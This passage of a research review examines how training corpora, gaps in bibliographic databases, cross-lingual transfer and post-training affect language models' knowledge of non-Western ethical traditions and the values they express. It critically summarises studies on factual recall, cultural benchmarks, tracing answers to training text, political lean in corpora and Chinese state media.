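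Switching to another general corpus would probably not have helped much. Facts common in one corpus were usually common in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the document counts in the Pile, C4 and three other collections.

Later work found a similar pattern across languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested an early Olmo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The logarithm of a fact's document count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it. Frequency predicted recall of any single fact less well. A cutoff for each language, such as 108 documents for English, correctly separated facts the model recalled from those it didn't between 60% and 84% of the time. Accuracy on English facts reached about 80% an eighth of the way through training and hardly rose with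 further training on the same data.

One study connects recall to a bibliographic database. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used the number of works that OpenAlex lists on a topic as a stand-in for how much text about it a model had seen. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, this formula fitted the scores best:

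score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters, evidently in billions, and S is the number of works in OpenAlex. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a score of 0.18 on a topic with 100 works, 0.35 with 10,000 and 0.57 with a million. Making the model ten times larger raises the predicted score as much as multiplying the number of works by about 1,600.

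The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores. The formula seems to matter less for the strongest models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, averaged 0.85, and its scores had almost no correlation with the number of works on a topic (0.02). Most of its references were right whatever the topic, which left little room for a correlation. Its scores still differed at the extremes, with 0.90 on climate change (about 1.2 million works) and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works).

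The scoring itself may favour indexed scholarship. The program that checked the references searched OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and DOI registries, so a model that correctly cited a monograph missing from all of them would lose marks. When people reviewed a sample, they found that the program had made 17 mistakes. Each time, it had failed to confirm a real work, although the reference also contained an error. The program comes from a company that one of the researchers co-founded.

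Being able to cite a work is also different from being able to explain its argument. The smallest model gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years of publication. Even with the right year, the list wouldn't show whether the model could explain what Dahl thought about democracy.

### Are rare facts missing or just hard to recall?

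A model that answers a question wrongly may still have learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate those the models had not stored from those they had stored but could not recall. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appeared and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked about it without the article, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig and which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

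GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately, but only 11–12% when they could reason first. Small models had stored far fewer facts. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, had stored 15%, compared with 77% for the largest, with 27 billion.

Rarity mainly affected how well the leading models recalled facts they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. It immediately recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-read pages and 63.3% of those from the least-read pages.

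This is good evidence against the assumption that a leading model knows little about anything obscure. But Wikipedia is a favourable case, because developers value it and many sites copy it. A model can learn much more easily from a rarely read Wikipedia page about a Senegalese philosopher than from the philosopher's own out-of-print book. A model might also complete some sentences by guessing from context, though Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts easy to guess.

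A model's ability to recall one version of a fact may also hide its ignorance of the others. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about rare facts that have several documented accounts. The three strongest models almost always gave at least one account. Giving every account was much harder. The best open-weight model did so for 52% of the questions, and open-weight models with fewer than ten billion parameters averaged 5%.

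This weakness could matter more in moral and political philosophy than in geography, because much of the field consists of disagreement. A model that described *sumak kawsay* as ancient Andean wisdom, without mentioning the dispute over its origin, would probably still get full marks on an ordinary quiz.

### Does knowledge cross from one language to another?

Current evidence suggests that models can use what they learned in one language to answer in another only part of the time. If they could always do this, it would matter much less that most work on *sumak kawsay* is in Spanish. English speakers could benefit from that work as long as developers kept Spanish text in the corpus.

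In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. They wrote 384 questions about them, such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, and translated each question into the other 11 languages. The transfer score is the share of a model's correct answers in the original language that remain correct in another.

| Model | Correct in both languages | Transfer score |
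|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |

The two figures for Gemini 2.0 Pro imply that it answered only about 64% of the questions correctly in the original language, and got about a third of those wrong when asked in another language. A shared script helped a great deal, with a transfer score of 100% from German to Indonesian but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese.

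Some apparent failures of transfer are failures of recall. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62% to 70%. Giving it the article's title raised the score to 76%. The model must already have known some of these facts, because the name of a language doesn't reveal, for example, who dubs Brad Pitt.

These models are now old, and newer ones probably transfer more knowledge between languages, but researchers still consider the problem unsolved. In November 2026, Lasik, Dušek and Lango introduced a harder benchmark of transfer from English to six other languages in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*. They write that much of what models learn from English sources still cannot be retrieved in other languages.

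Goldman's team could not inspect the models' training data, so they assumed that a fact absent from the French Wikipedia was also rare in other French text. Oji, Braun and colleagues avoided this assumption by editing the training data (*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, 2026). They took a small model trained on English text and continued its training on Persian. For one version, they deleted every Persian sentence that named the subject of any of 500 chosen facts. For another, they deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence about those facts.

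They then tested the models in Persian on multiple-choice questions with five options. The original English model scored 26.0%, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing. Training on all the Persian text raised the score to 46.6%, and deleting text at random made little difference (47.2%). With the sentences about the subjects removed, the score was only 32.4%. So about 70% of the improvement from Persian training depended on Persian text about those subjects.

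The same experiment gives an idea of how much an English-only filter can remove. Of the 500 facts, 114 concerned people and things from the Persian-speaking world. The median Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English text, while a subject with no special tie to Iran, such as Albert Einstein, appeared about 196,000 times. In the Persian text, Persian subjects appeared around 40,000 times and the others around 35,000. A developer who removed the Persian text would therefore lose nearly all mentions of a typical Persian subject.

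This model evidently learned very little about Persian subjects from the English text, so it had little knowledge of them to transfer to Persian. Even in English, the version without the Persian sentences correctly answered only 21.1% of questions about Persian subjects, about what guessing would give, compared with 60.6% of the others. The paper puts more weight on the finding that only 25.0% of known Persian-related facts transferred to Persian, compared with 41.5% of general ones. But the 25.0% is six facts out of 24, too few to conclude much from.

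The model was also tiny, with 572 million parameters. A leading model could well learn a fact from 284 mentions, and would probably recall many more of the Persian facts in English. The experiment shows how knowledge can be lost, but it doesn't estimate how much a current chatbot has lost.

None of these tests cover arguments, either. Liu and colleagues found that transfer from English mostly helped with facts involving names, which often look alike in languages with the same alphabet. "Ubuntu" is the same word in an English article and a Portuguese one, so a model may easily connect the two. Counting correct names doesn't show whether the model also connects an argument about personhood in one article with an objection in the other.

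### Three failures that can look the same

A model that says nothing useful about a tradition may have any of three problems:

- It lacks the material.
- It has the material only through English-language secondary accounts.
- It has the material but does not bring it up unless asked.

*Sumak kawsay* is a good subject for a test that could distinguish these failures. Readers of English can easily find Eduardo Gudynas's favourable account, but are less likely to come across the eco-Marxists or the scholars who question the idea's ancient origin. The table shows the expected results for each failure.

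| What the tester does | Model lacks the material | Model has only English secondary accounts | Model has the material but leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how a country should judge whether its people live well | No mention | No mention, or a stock phrase | No mention |
| Asks what *sumak kawsay* means | Vague or wrong | Fluent and close to Gudynas's view | Fluent and covers several views |
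| Asks where the idea came from and who disagrees | Wrong | Mostly one side | Several sides |
| Gives the opening of a Spanish article and asks what its author goes on to argue | Wrong | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Supplies the whole article and asks the same | Right | Right | Right |

The opening question can't show which of the three failures occurred, because any of them can cause the same omission in a model's answer. A researcher who asked only that question would not know whether to change the training data or the way the model answers.

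Asking a model to continue a Spanish article adapts the method of Calderon and colleagues, but a model trained on enough related writing could predict the argument of an essay on development without having seen it. A tester could reduce this problem by choosing unexpected claims and including some articles published after the model's training ended. If the model continued the new articles as accurately as the old ones, it would be inferring the arguments rather than recalling them.

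Supplying the whole article checks whether the model can understand the material. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94% of the *ECLeKTic* questions correctly in both languages when given the relevant article, even in another language, and 35% without it. A model that failed at this stage would have trouble with reading or reasoning, so its score on the other questions would be weak evidence about its training data.

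The tester should also ask every question in both Spanish and English. If a model explains the eco-Marxist position in Spanish but not in English, it clearly contains the information. If it gives the same Gudynas-like summary in both languages, it probably learned mainly from English accounts. But Gudynas is also widely cited in Spanish, so answers to the other questions would need to support that conclusion.

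Multiple-choice versions are easier to mark but can badly overstate knowledge. Oji and colleagues tested their model with two sets of wrong answers. When the wrong answers came at random from other questions, the model also got 55.2% of known Persian-related facts right in Persian, a higher share than for general facts. When all the wrong answers were plausible, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian poet's birthplace, it got 25.0% right. An exam in Confucian ethics would have the same weakness if only one option in each question sounded Chinese.

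### What have tests of non-Western thought found?

Some older tests cover customs and norms, which are related to ethics but distinct from ethical traditions. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) summarises several, including CulturalBench, which has 1,696 human-written questions about subjects such as food, festivals and etiquette in 45 regions. People answered about 92% correctly, while leading models of the GPT-4 generation scored between 30% and 60% on the hardest version. The models did worst on questions about the Middle East, North Africa and parts of South America.

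These scores are too old to describe current models, but the errors are still informative because some did not come from simple ignorance. Asked what utensils Chinese people use, a model might answer "chopsticks" and leave out spoons. Plum and colleagues also describe a study of proverbs, a common way to pass on moral advice, in which models could memorize a saying without understanding its use. In another test, about social norms in 75 countries, the best model judged behaviour correctly about 82% of the time when told the relevant norm, compared with 95% for people. The training data can't fully explain these mistakes, because the question included the norm.

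In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested models' moral judgement in six languages. Native speakers checked 1,852 dilemmas that a model had adapted to local settings, for instance by replacing Amazon with a Korean technology company. The models being tested then had to decide what a character with certain values would approve of. The table gives the scores, out of 100, of three small models before any special training.

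| Model | English, Chinese and Spanish | Korean, Hindi and Malay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.2 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.6 | 52.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 66.7 | 55.2 |

The gap of 11 to 16 points is consistent with weaker training in Korean, Hindi and Malay. The question describes the character's values, so a model could do well without having read anything by a Korean or Indian philosopher. The gap may therefore come from poorer reading comprehension in those languages rather than less knowledge of ethics.

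The study also shows how easily a test can describe one tradition in another's terms. It gives the models a list of moral theories and other principles to reason with. In one example, a model working in Korean chose contractarianism, a choice that Lee and colleagues say reflects Confucian values. Contractarianism derives moral rules from agreements between individuals and owes a great deal to Thomas Hobbes. Confucian ethics usually starts with roles and relationships that people did not agree to, such as being somebody's daughter. If a model learned about Confucian ethics only through such comparisons, its answers could sound informed but misrepresent the tradition.

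**African theories of development.** The South African study *Insidious by Design* put four questions about development to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026, mostly using the free versions. The questions included "How can African countries achieve development?" and "What do developing countries need?" The answers followed mainstream development economics, with brief criticism of colonialism. None of the 16 answers mentioned Frantz Fanon, Samir Amin, Achille Mbembe or Walter Rodney's argument that colonial extraction caused Africa's underdevelopment. One mentioned Dambisa Moyo's criticism of aid.

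This is clear evidence of omission in those answers. The researchers also call the typical answer "almost entirely ignorant of the African intellectual tradition" and suggest that the training data contain too little of that tradition for it to appear. But they inferred this ignorance from the omission, without asking the chatbots about Amin or Rodney, and they acknowledge elsewhere that models can write about African thinkers when asked.

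Missing scholarship is an even less likely explanation in this case. Fanon and Rodney are famous, and their main books are available in English. The study describes the work of Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, another scholar the answers omitted, as among the most widely cited in its field. The study also lacks a human comparison, and plenty of economists would answer "What do developing countries need?" without naming Amin. The omission can still do harm, because a student who has never heard of Amin won't know to ask about him.

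In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 questions seeking everyday advice, such as whether friends may lie to each other. An answer got full credit if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader. On average, 8.4% of answers did.

That figure covers 150 questions selected from an original 343, so it does not describe everyday advice in general. The researchers asked 1,125 people in the United States whether they would expect an answer to mention religion, and kept the questions where these expectations differed most from the models' answers. Across the original questions, the average expectation was close to "maybe". One of the selected questions was "How old is the universe?", to which GPT-5.4 gave the scientific answer.

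The results have other problems. An answer that the paper presents as having no religious content recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others. The paper also says in one place that models mentioned religion relatively often in answers about grief, and in another that grief was among the topics where they mentioned it least. These problems make it hard to trust the paper's claim that models treat religion as an abstract subject and not as a practical resource.

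The benchmark counts a mention of a Baptist pastor as much as one of a Buddhist monk, so it doesn't test non-Western thought. It is still useful here because English-language text contains an enormous amount about Christianity, and GPT-5.5's training data surely included material on prayer. If models rarely mention even Christianity in answers to these questions, the absence of Ubuntu or Confucius from their answers to similar ones is poor evidence that they lack the material. Wingate and colleagues suggest, without inferring ignorance, that safety policies, training incentives and habits of response may favour secular advice. That explanation concerns the values models express.

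None of these studies thoroughly tested a current leading model with questions about authors, arguments and disagreements in Islamic, Confucian, Buddhist, Hindu or African ethics. Recent models score high on rare Wikipedia facts, so the best ones would probably do well on basic questions about all five traditions. They are weaker at giving every account of a disputed fact, which suggests they would do less well on disagreements within a tradition.

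### Missing scholarship or missing web text?

People often attribute models' weak performance outside English to a shortage of online text. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* reports that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses and argues that models will be less useful in languages with little text. That is plausible, but the article does not measure any model's performance, and it covers web text of every kind, not scholarly writing in particular.

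The experiments show that text about a subject matters, but they also fail to show that scholarly text matters more than, or differently from, other text. Kandpal and colleagues deleted every document they could find about a fact, whether it was a journal article or a fan page. Oji and colleagues deleted sentences from a general Persian web corpus.

Smith and colleagues counted scholarly works in OpenAlex, but only as a stand-in for text in general. Climate change, for example, has more papers than rural school dropout, and also more news reports, blog posts and Wikipedia pages. A low count could also mean either that scholars have neglected a topic or that OpenAlex has missed their work on it. All 24 topics were in English, where OpenAlex's coverage is probably best.

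None of these studies links a model's errors to scholarship missing from a database, as opposed to a general shortage of text. Researchers could test this better with OpenAlex, which lacks most of China's core journals in philosophy and religion. They could choose some debates that took place mostly in the journals it includes and others mostly in the missing ones, match them for the amount of ordinary web text about them, and question a model on both in Chinese. If the model answered equally well on both sets, absence from OpenAlex would probably not be the cause of its errors. A difference would be harder to interpret, because journals that OpenAlex includes may also be easier to find and read online.

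The questions in such a test would have to go beyond definitions. A model can learn from encyclopedias, news reports and popular books that Ubuntu concerns relationships and community, even if its training data included no philosophy journals. It would probably miss material that appears mainly in scholarship, such as who objects to a theory of personhood based on community and how the theory's defenders reply.

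## Where do the values a model expresses come from?

Language models probably get most of their expressed values from ordinary web text and from post-training. Scholarship seems to contribute less, but nobody has measured its share well. Some researchers have searched training data for text that resembles a model's moral answers, and others have compared the politics of a corpus with those of the model trained on it. A few have changed the training and checked whether the answers changed, and of the three methods, only this one can show a cause.

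### Moral answers in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) put moral questions to 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The researchers machine-translated three of the four tests, which were originally in English or Chinese. For the fourth, UniMoral, people had judged dilemmas separately in each language. Scores run from 0 to 1 and rise as a model agrees more often with the human judgements.

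On UniMoral, agreement was highest in English (0.75) and lowest in Hindi (0.32), with Arabic at 0.47 and the other three languages between 0.57 and 0.63. The models may hold values closer to those of English speakers, or they may read and reason less well in Hindi. On the Chinese test, the models scored highest in Russian even though Chinese annotators had supplied the correct answers, which suggests that values are not the whole explanation.

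Some differences between a model's answers in different languages look like misreadings. In one example, a person stops exercising with a trainer who is taking a break because of overwork. The model accepted this excuse in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic, it rejected the excuse on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively, a reason that has little to do with Arab values.

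Farid and colleagues also studied the reasons one model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its answers. A second model scored each explanation against ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on overall welfare, scored highest in every language except Hindi, where the highest score went to deontology, the ethics of duties and rules. The Chinese explanations showed no clear emphasis on harmony or the group. But the frameworks the paper discusses, such as utilitarianism and social contract theory, are standard headings in English-language ethics textbooks, so the second model may have counted some Confucian arguments under other names.

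### Tracing moral answers to training text

To look for sources, the same researchers used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They used a tool called OLMoTrace to search the data for phrases that also appeared in the model's answers. For 26,382 English answers, more than 90% of the matched documents came from a large web crawl. Much smaller shares came from academic papers in peS2o, post-training examples, mid-training text and Wikipedia. Pretraining data accounted for 96.4% of the matches, mid-training data for 0.8% and post-training data for 2.8%.

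These shares partly reflect how much text each source contains. The web crawl made up the great majority of OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, while peS2o made up 1.5%, so a search for phrases about cooking would also find most of them in the crawl. A more informative test would be to check whether moral answers match academic papers more often than answers about cooking do. The 2.8% from post-training is more striking, because that stage used far less than 1% of the text. But Farid and colleagues point out that this may only mean that post-training examples are written in the same style as the answers.

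The model does not seem to have recited memorised verdicts, since only about 3.1% of the tokens in its English answers matched training text word for word. Most of the matching tokens were in the model's step-by-step reasoning, and about 1% were in the decision itself, though decisions are short and have little text to match. Right and wrong answers also matched equally often.

Farid and colleagues say that the matches do not show which documents caused a judgement. If an answer contains "the greatest good for the greatest number", the model could have learned the phrase from any of thousands of web pages. It could also have learned the idea from a philosophy paper that words it differently, and the search would miss that paper. Some matches are only wording copied from the question or stock phrases such as "Step 1". The search gives no information about the origin of the roughly 97% of tokens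 that have no match.

Academic text may matter more than its volume suggests. The developers gave peS2o extra weight in mid-training, and documents from the smaller academic and instructional collections were sometimes at least as relevant as web pages. But the relevance score depends on shared vocabulary, so a paper that mentions the "categorical imperative" will score well against an answer that does too, whether or not the model learned anything from the paper.

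Scholarship can also reach a model second-hand. The web page that matched English answers most often was a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making in management, followed by a debate about utilitarianism and then a Christian pastor's blog. The textbook and the debate both pass on philosophers' ideas, which a model could learn without seeing an academic paper. This works well for utilitarianism, which English-language textbooks cover thoroughly, but probably less well for Yoruba ethics.

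Answers in other languages matched different sources. The web crawl supplied 72–78% of the matches for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, about 51% for Chinese and 18% for Russian. Farid and colleagues conclude that similar moral reasoning can arise from different training text. The evidence is indirect because they compared reasoning across languages in Qwen3.5-27B but traced the sources of a different model, OLMo 2. They also traced only 970 UniMoral answers for the five languages other than English.

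### Do models share the politics of their training data?

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) sampled the English training data of three open models and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Well over 90% were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios ranging from 1.66:1 to 6.29:1.

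| Training data | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
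| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles the labelling models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. A separate check based on the known leanings of news outlets also found more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in Olmo 3's and Falcon 2's data.

The Pile had the highest ratio among the pretraining corpora, and it contains a lot of scholarship, including philosophy papers from PhilPapers. That doesn't show that scholarship caused the lean, because the Pile differs from the other corpora in many ways and the study has no separate figures for academic papers.

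The researchers then compared the data with the models' own opinions on eight policy issues, such as environmental protection, migration and social welfare. They used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, for instance that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, with varied wording, and got a score for each issue from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour). The documents got a comparable score:

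score = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A policy with 300 documents for it and 100 against it has a score of 0.5. Each comparison of a model with a dataset consists of eight pairs of scores. Across seven such comparisons, the average correlation was 0.88.

A correlation over eight points has to exceed about 0.71 to pass the conventional test of significance, which means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together more than chance would usually produce. Six of the seven correlations passed, but eight points are too few to show precisely how strong the relationship is. Falcon 2's correlation was 0.88, with a margin of error from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's was 0.66, with a margin that includes zero. The seven results are also not independent, since five come from versions of Olmo 3.

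The correlation between models' opinions and their training data also cannot show that a model learned its political opinions from its own corpus. The four pretraining and mid-training datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2's opinions would probably match Olmo 3's data nearly as well as they match Falcon 2's own data. The models also tend to favour four of the policies and oppose three. If the documents divide in the same way, this split alone could produce a high correlation, even if the models and the data rank the policies within each group differently.

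Ceron and colleagues call their results "associative rather than causal". The results concern left and right in Western politics, and a corpus could be balanced between the two but contain nothing from Islamic political thought.

### An experiment with Chinese state media

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of cause with an experiment in *State media control influences large language models*. They took Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on Chinese news articles scripted by the government. They trained other copies on unscripted state-controlled news about similar events, or on random Chinese web pages. Every copy then received the same kind of post-training in English.

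After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other texts also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on random web pages answered yes. The one trained on unscripted news answered that it was a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered no.

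Pretraining text can therefore change a model's political judgements, and ordinary post-training does not necessarily undo the change. The effect may have been unusually large, though, because the pretraining data contained little other Chinese text and the articles came at the end of pretraining. The same 6,400 articles scattered through trillions of tokens would presumably have had less influence.

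Waight and colleagues also found that a source with a small share of a corpus can have a much larger share of the text on particular subjects. Text from state-coordinated media matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere on the web.

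State media may have become more important since those tests. Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search for state media in pretraining corpora to 136 countries and 114 languages.

Scholarship could have a similarly concentrated influence. Academic papers are a small part of any general corpus, but they may be a large part of what people have written about *sumak kawsay*. But a government gives its articles away because it wants newspapers and websites to copy them, while many journals charge readers, and few websites would republish a 20-page article on Andean political theory.

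### Pretraining or post-training?

Researchers disagree about which stage of training matters more, partly because they measure different things. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue that moral structure comes from pretraining and that post-training only modifies it. They compared seven base models, which have had no post-training, with their post-trained versions. Their analysis used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

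For each of five moral concerns, the researchers looked for a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguished that concern from the others. They then tested whether the pattern also distinguished Reddit posts that people had labelled with that concern. It did in all 35 combinations of base model and concern, although some of the differences were small. Post-training strengthened the pattern for care in one Llama model but weakened all five patterns in one Qwen model. When the researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern themselves, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted in the expected direction in nearly every case.

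The study is good evidence that base models have already learned moral distinctions, but weaker evidence about the values they express. A model may distinguish disloyalty from unfairness very well and still give loyalty almost no weight when a user asks whether to report a cousin's tax fraud.

**Example answers.** *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured expressed values more directly, by training the same base models on two different sets of example answers and asking them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. One set, WildChat, consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral answers. Training on it raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of the training. With the other set, Alpaca, the share of neutral answers hardly changed,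 but the share of supportive ones rose by 15 points.

Models with the same pretraining can therefore express different values. WildChat also shows how a developer can pass an older chatbot's habits on to a new model by using the older chatbot's conversations as training examples.

Bhatia and colleagues found that the next stage, training on preferences, usually changed values little, because the preferred and rejected answers tended to take similar positions. But some shifts were fairly large. Supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 points with one training method and 27 with another. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so their results can't show that pretraining matters less.

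In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied post-training that favours one side of a cultural disagreement. They gave models everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, for example one individualist and one collectivist, and always rewarded the same side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even when they had originally leaned the other way. These included questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training.

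With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. Usually, they could no longer identify which answer fitted that side. The researchers then trained a Llama model to match answers with perspectives. After a few training steps, its success at both identifying and following the other side rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers mostly stayed the same.

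The quick recovery suggests that the model had retained some knowledge of the other perspective. Some models that no longer chose the collectivist option could still argue for it in their own words, at least until further training weakened that ability too. Someone relying on a multiple-choice test might therefore conclude that a model had never learned a tradition when post-training had only made the knowledge harder to use. Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided training, and they warn that it does not represent the mixed training of commercial models.

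One explanation consistent with these results is that pretraining provides moral concepts and some initial leanings, and post-training then strengthens, weakens or replaces the leanings it addresses. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already had the same political leanings as its later versions, but its pretraining and post-training data also lean the same way. A better way to separate the effects of the two stages would be to take two pretraining corpora with opposite leanings and two post-training sets with opposite leanings, and train a model on each of the four combinations. If the models' answers depended only on the post-training set, the leanings of the pretraining corpus would hardly matter.

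Waight and colleagues ran about half of this test by varying the pretraining text and keeping the post-training the same. The effect may have survived because general English post-training has little to do with China's government. If so, adding Ubuntu scholarship to a model's pretraining may do less to change its advice. Even if post-training examples never mention Ubuntu, many of them give advice about jobs, parents and money, subjects on which Ubuntu might lead to a different answer.

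### Do Chinese models express Chinese values?

A model's values do not seem to come mainly from the society that built it. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that thousands of Chinese and American people had also answered, one on moral concerns and one on whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. All 20 models answered more like the Americans than the Chinese.

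On the survey about justifiable acts, this gap was only about a tenth smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the other survey, the researchers found no reliable difference between the two groups in the main comparison. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, helped only slightly.

Other researchers report that models resemble their home cultures. Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 was individualist, while a Chinese model was collectivist and more accepting of hierarchy. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than ChatGPT and Gemini did. Segerer had also predicted that DeepSeek would rate benevolence and concern for all people higher, but it did not.

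| Study | Models | Questions | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslett and colleagues | 10 Chinese, 10 American | 55 survey items, each asked 20 times per condition | Chinese and American people's answers to the same items |
| Segerer | 1 Chinese, 2 American | 40 questionnaire items | The other models |
| Fenech-Borg and colleagues | 1 Chinese, 1 American | 200 specially written prompts, each asked once | National scores for cultural values |

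These findings conflict less than they seem to. On a scale where the average American is at 0 and the average Chinese person is at 10, an American model might be at 1 and a Chinese model at 2. The Chinese model would be slightly closer to the Chinese average, but both models would be far closer to the American one. A study that compares only the two models would find a cultural difference, while one that compares them with people would find that both seem American.

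The study by Haslett and colleagues has the strongest design because it tests many models and compares them directly with humans. The study by Fenech-Borg and colleagues deserves little weight because it compares only one model from each country. Any two models will differ somewhat, so this comparison can't show that the country is the reason. The description of the methods is also unclear about which Chinese model the researchers used, naming ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen as examples.

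Segerer's result may have more to do with how a chatbot describes itself than with culture. Respondents to the questionnaire rate how much they resemble, for example, a person who wants to impress others. DeepSeek tended to reply that an AI has no ambitions, while Gemini treated being useful as a kind of success.

The same problem affects the American result to some extent. Models and Americans both gave their highest ratings to statements about care, such as avoiding harm to others, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. Leaving out the care items shrank the gap on that survey by about a third. Developers everywhere train chatbots to be harmless, so part of what looks American may be typical of chatbots. That can't explain the whole result, because the models were also closer to Americans on homosexuality and casual sex. All 20 models are also well out of date.

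Political questions may give different results from moral ones. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares models' ratings of political figures and finds differences that generally follow region and language. The region where a model is developed affects its training text, its languages and the rules on what it may say, and the researchers could not separate these influences. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A Chinese model might therefore follow the government's position on Taiwan and still answer questions about divorce much as an American model would.

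Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about why Chinese models resemble Americans. The possible causes they suggest are the large share of English text online, training on the outputs of American models, and similar post-training methods. None of these has much to do with which journals Scopus includes.

### How much could database gaps explain?

No study estimates how much of the skew in models' values comes from gaps in bibliographic databases. For broad moral and political attitudes, the share is probably small. Academic PDFs and arXiv papers from all fields made up about a seventh of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Scholarship on ethics is a tiny part of that seventh, so it would have very little influence if every token counted equally.

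This is not a strict upper limit, because some tokens have more influence than others, as the experiment with 6,400 news articles shows. But people discuss homosexuality, divorce and the punishment of children in news reports, novels, sermons and online forums, and developers address many of these subjects in post-training. Adding every missing Chinese philosophy journal to a corpus would probably change a model's answers on these subjects very little. Chinese developers presumably use far more Chinese text than the makers of Olmo, and their models still answered more like Americans.

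Database gaps could explain more of the values a model expresses on narrow questions where scholars have written much of the available text. One example is whether *sumak kawsay* permits a country to expand mining to pay for schools. A model whose training data lacks the eco-Marxist answer can't compare it with the others. But even a model trained on every article on the subject might give the usual advice about balancing growth and the environment, if its post-training rewarded that advice.

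## Do models repeat the gap when they recommend or search for literature?

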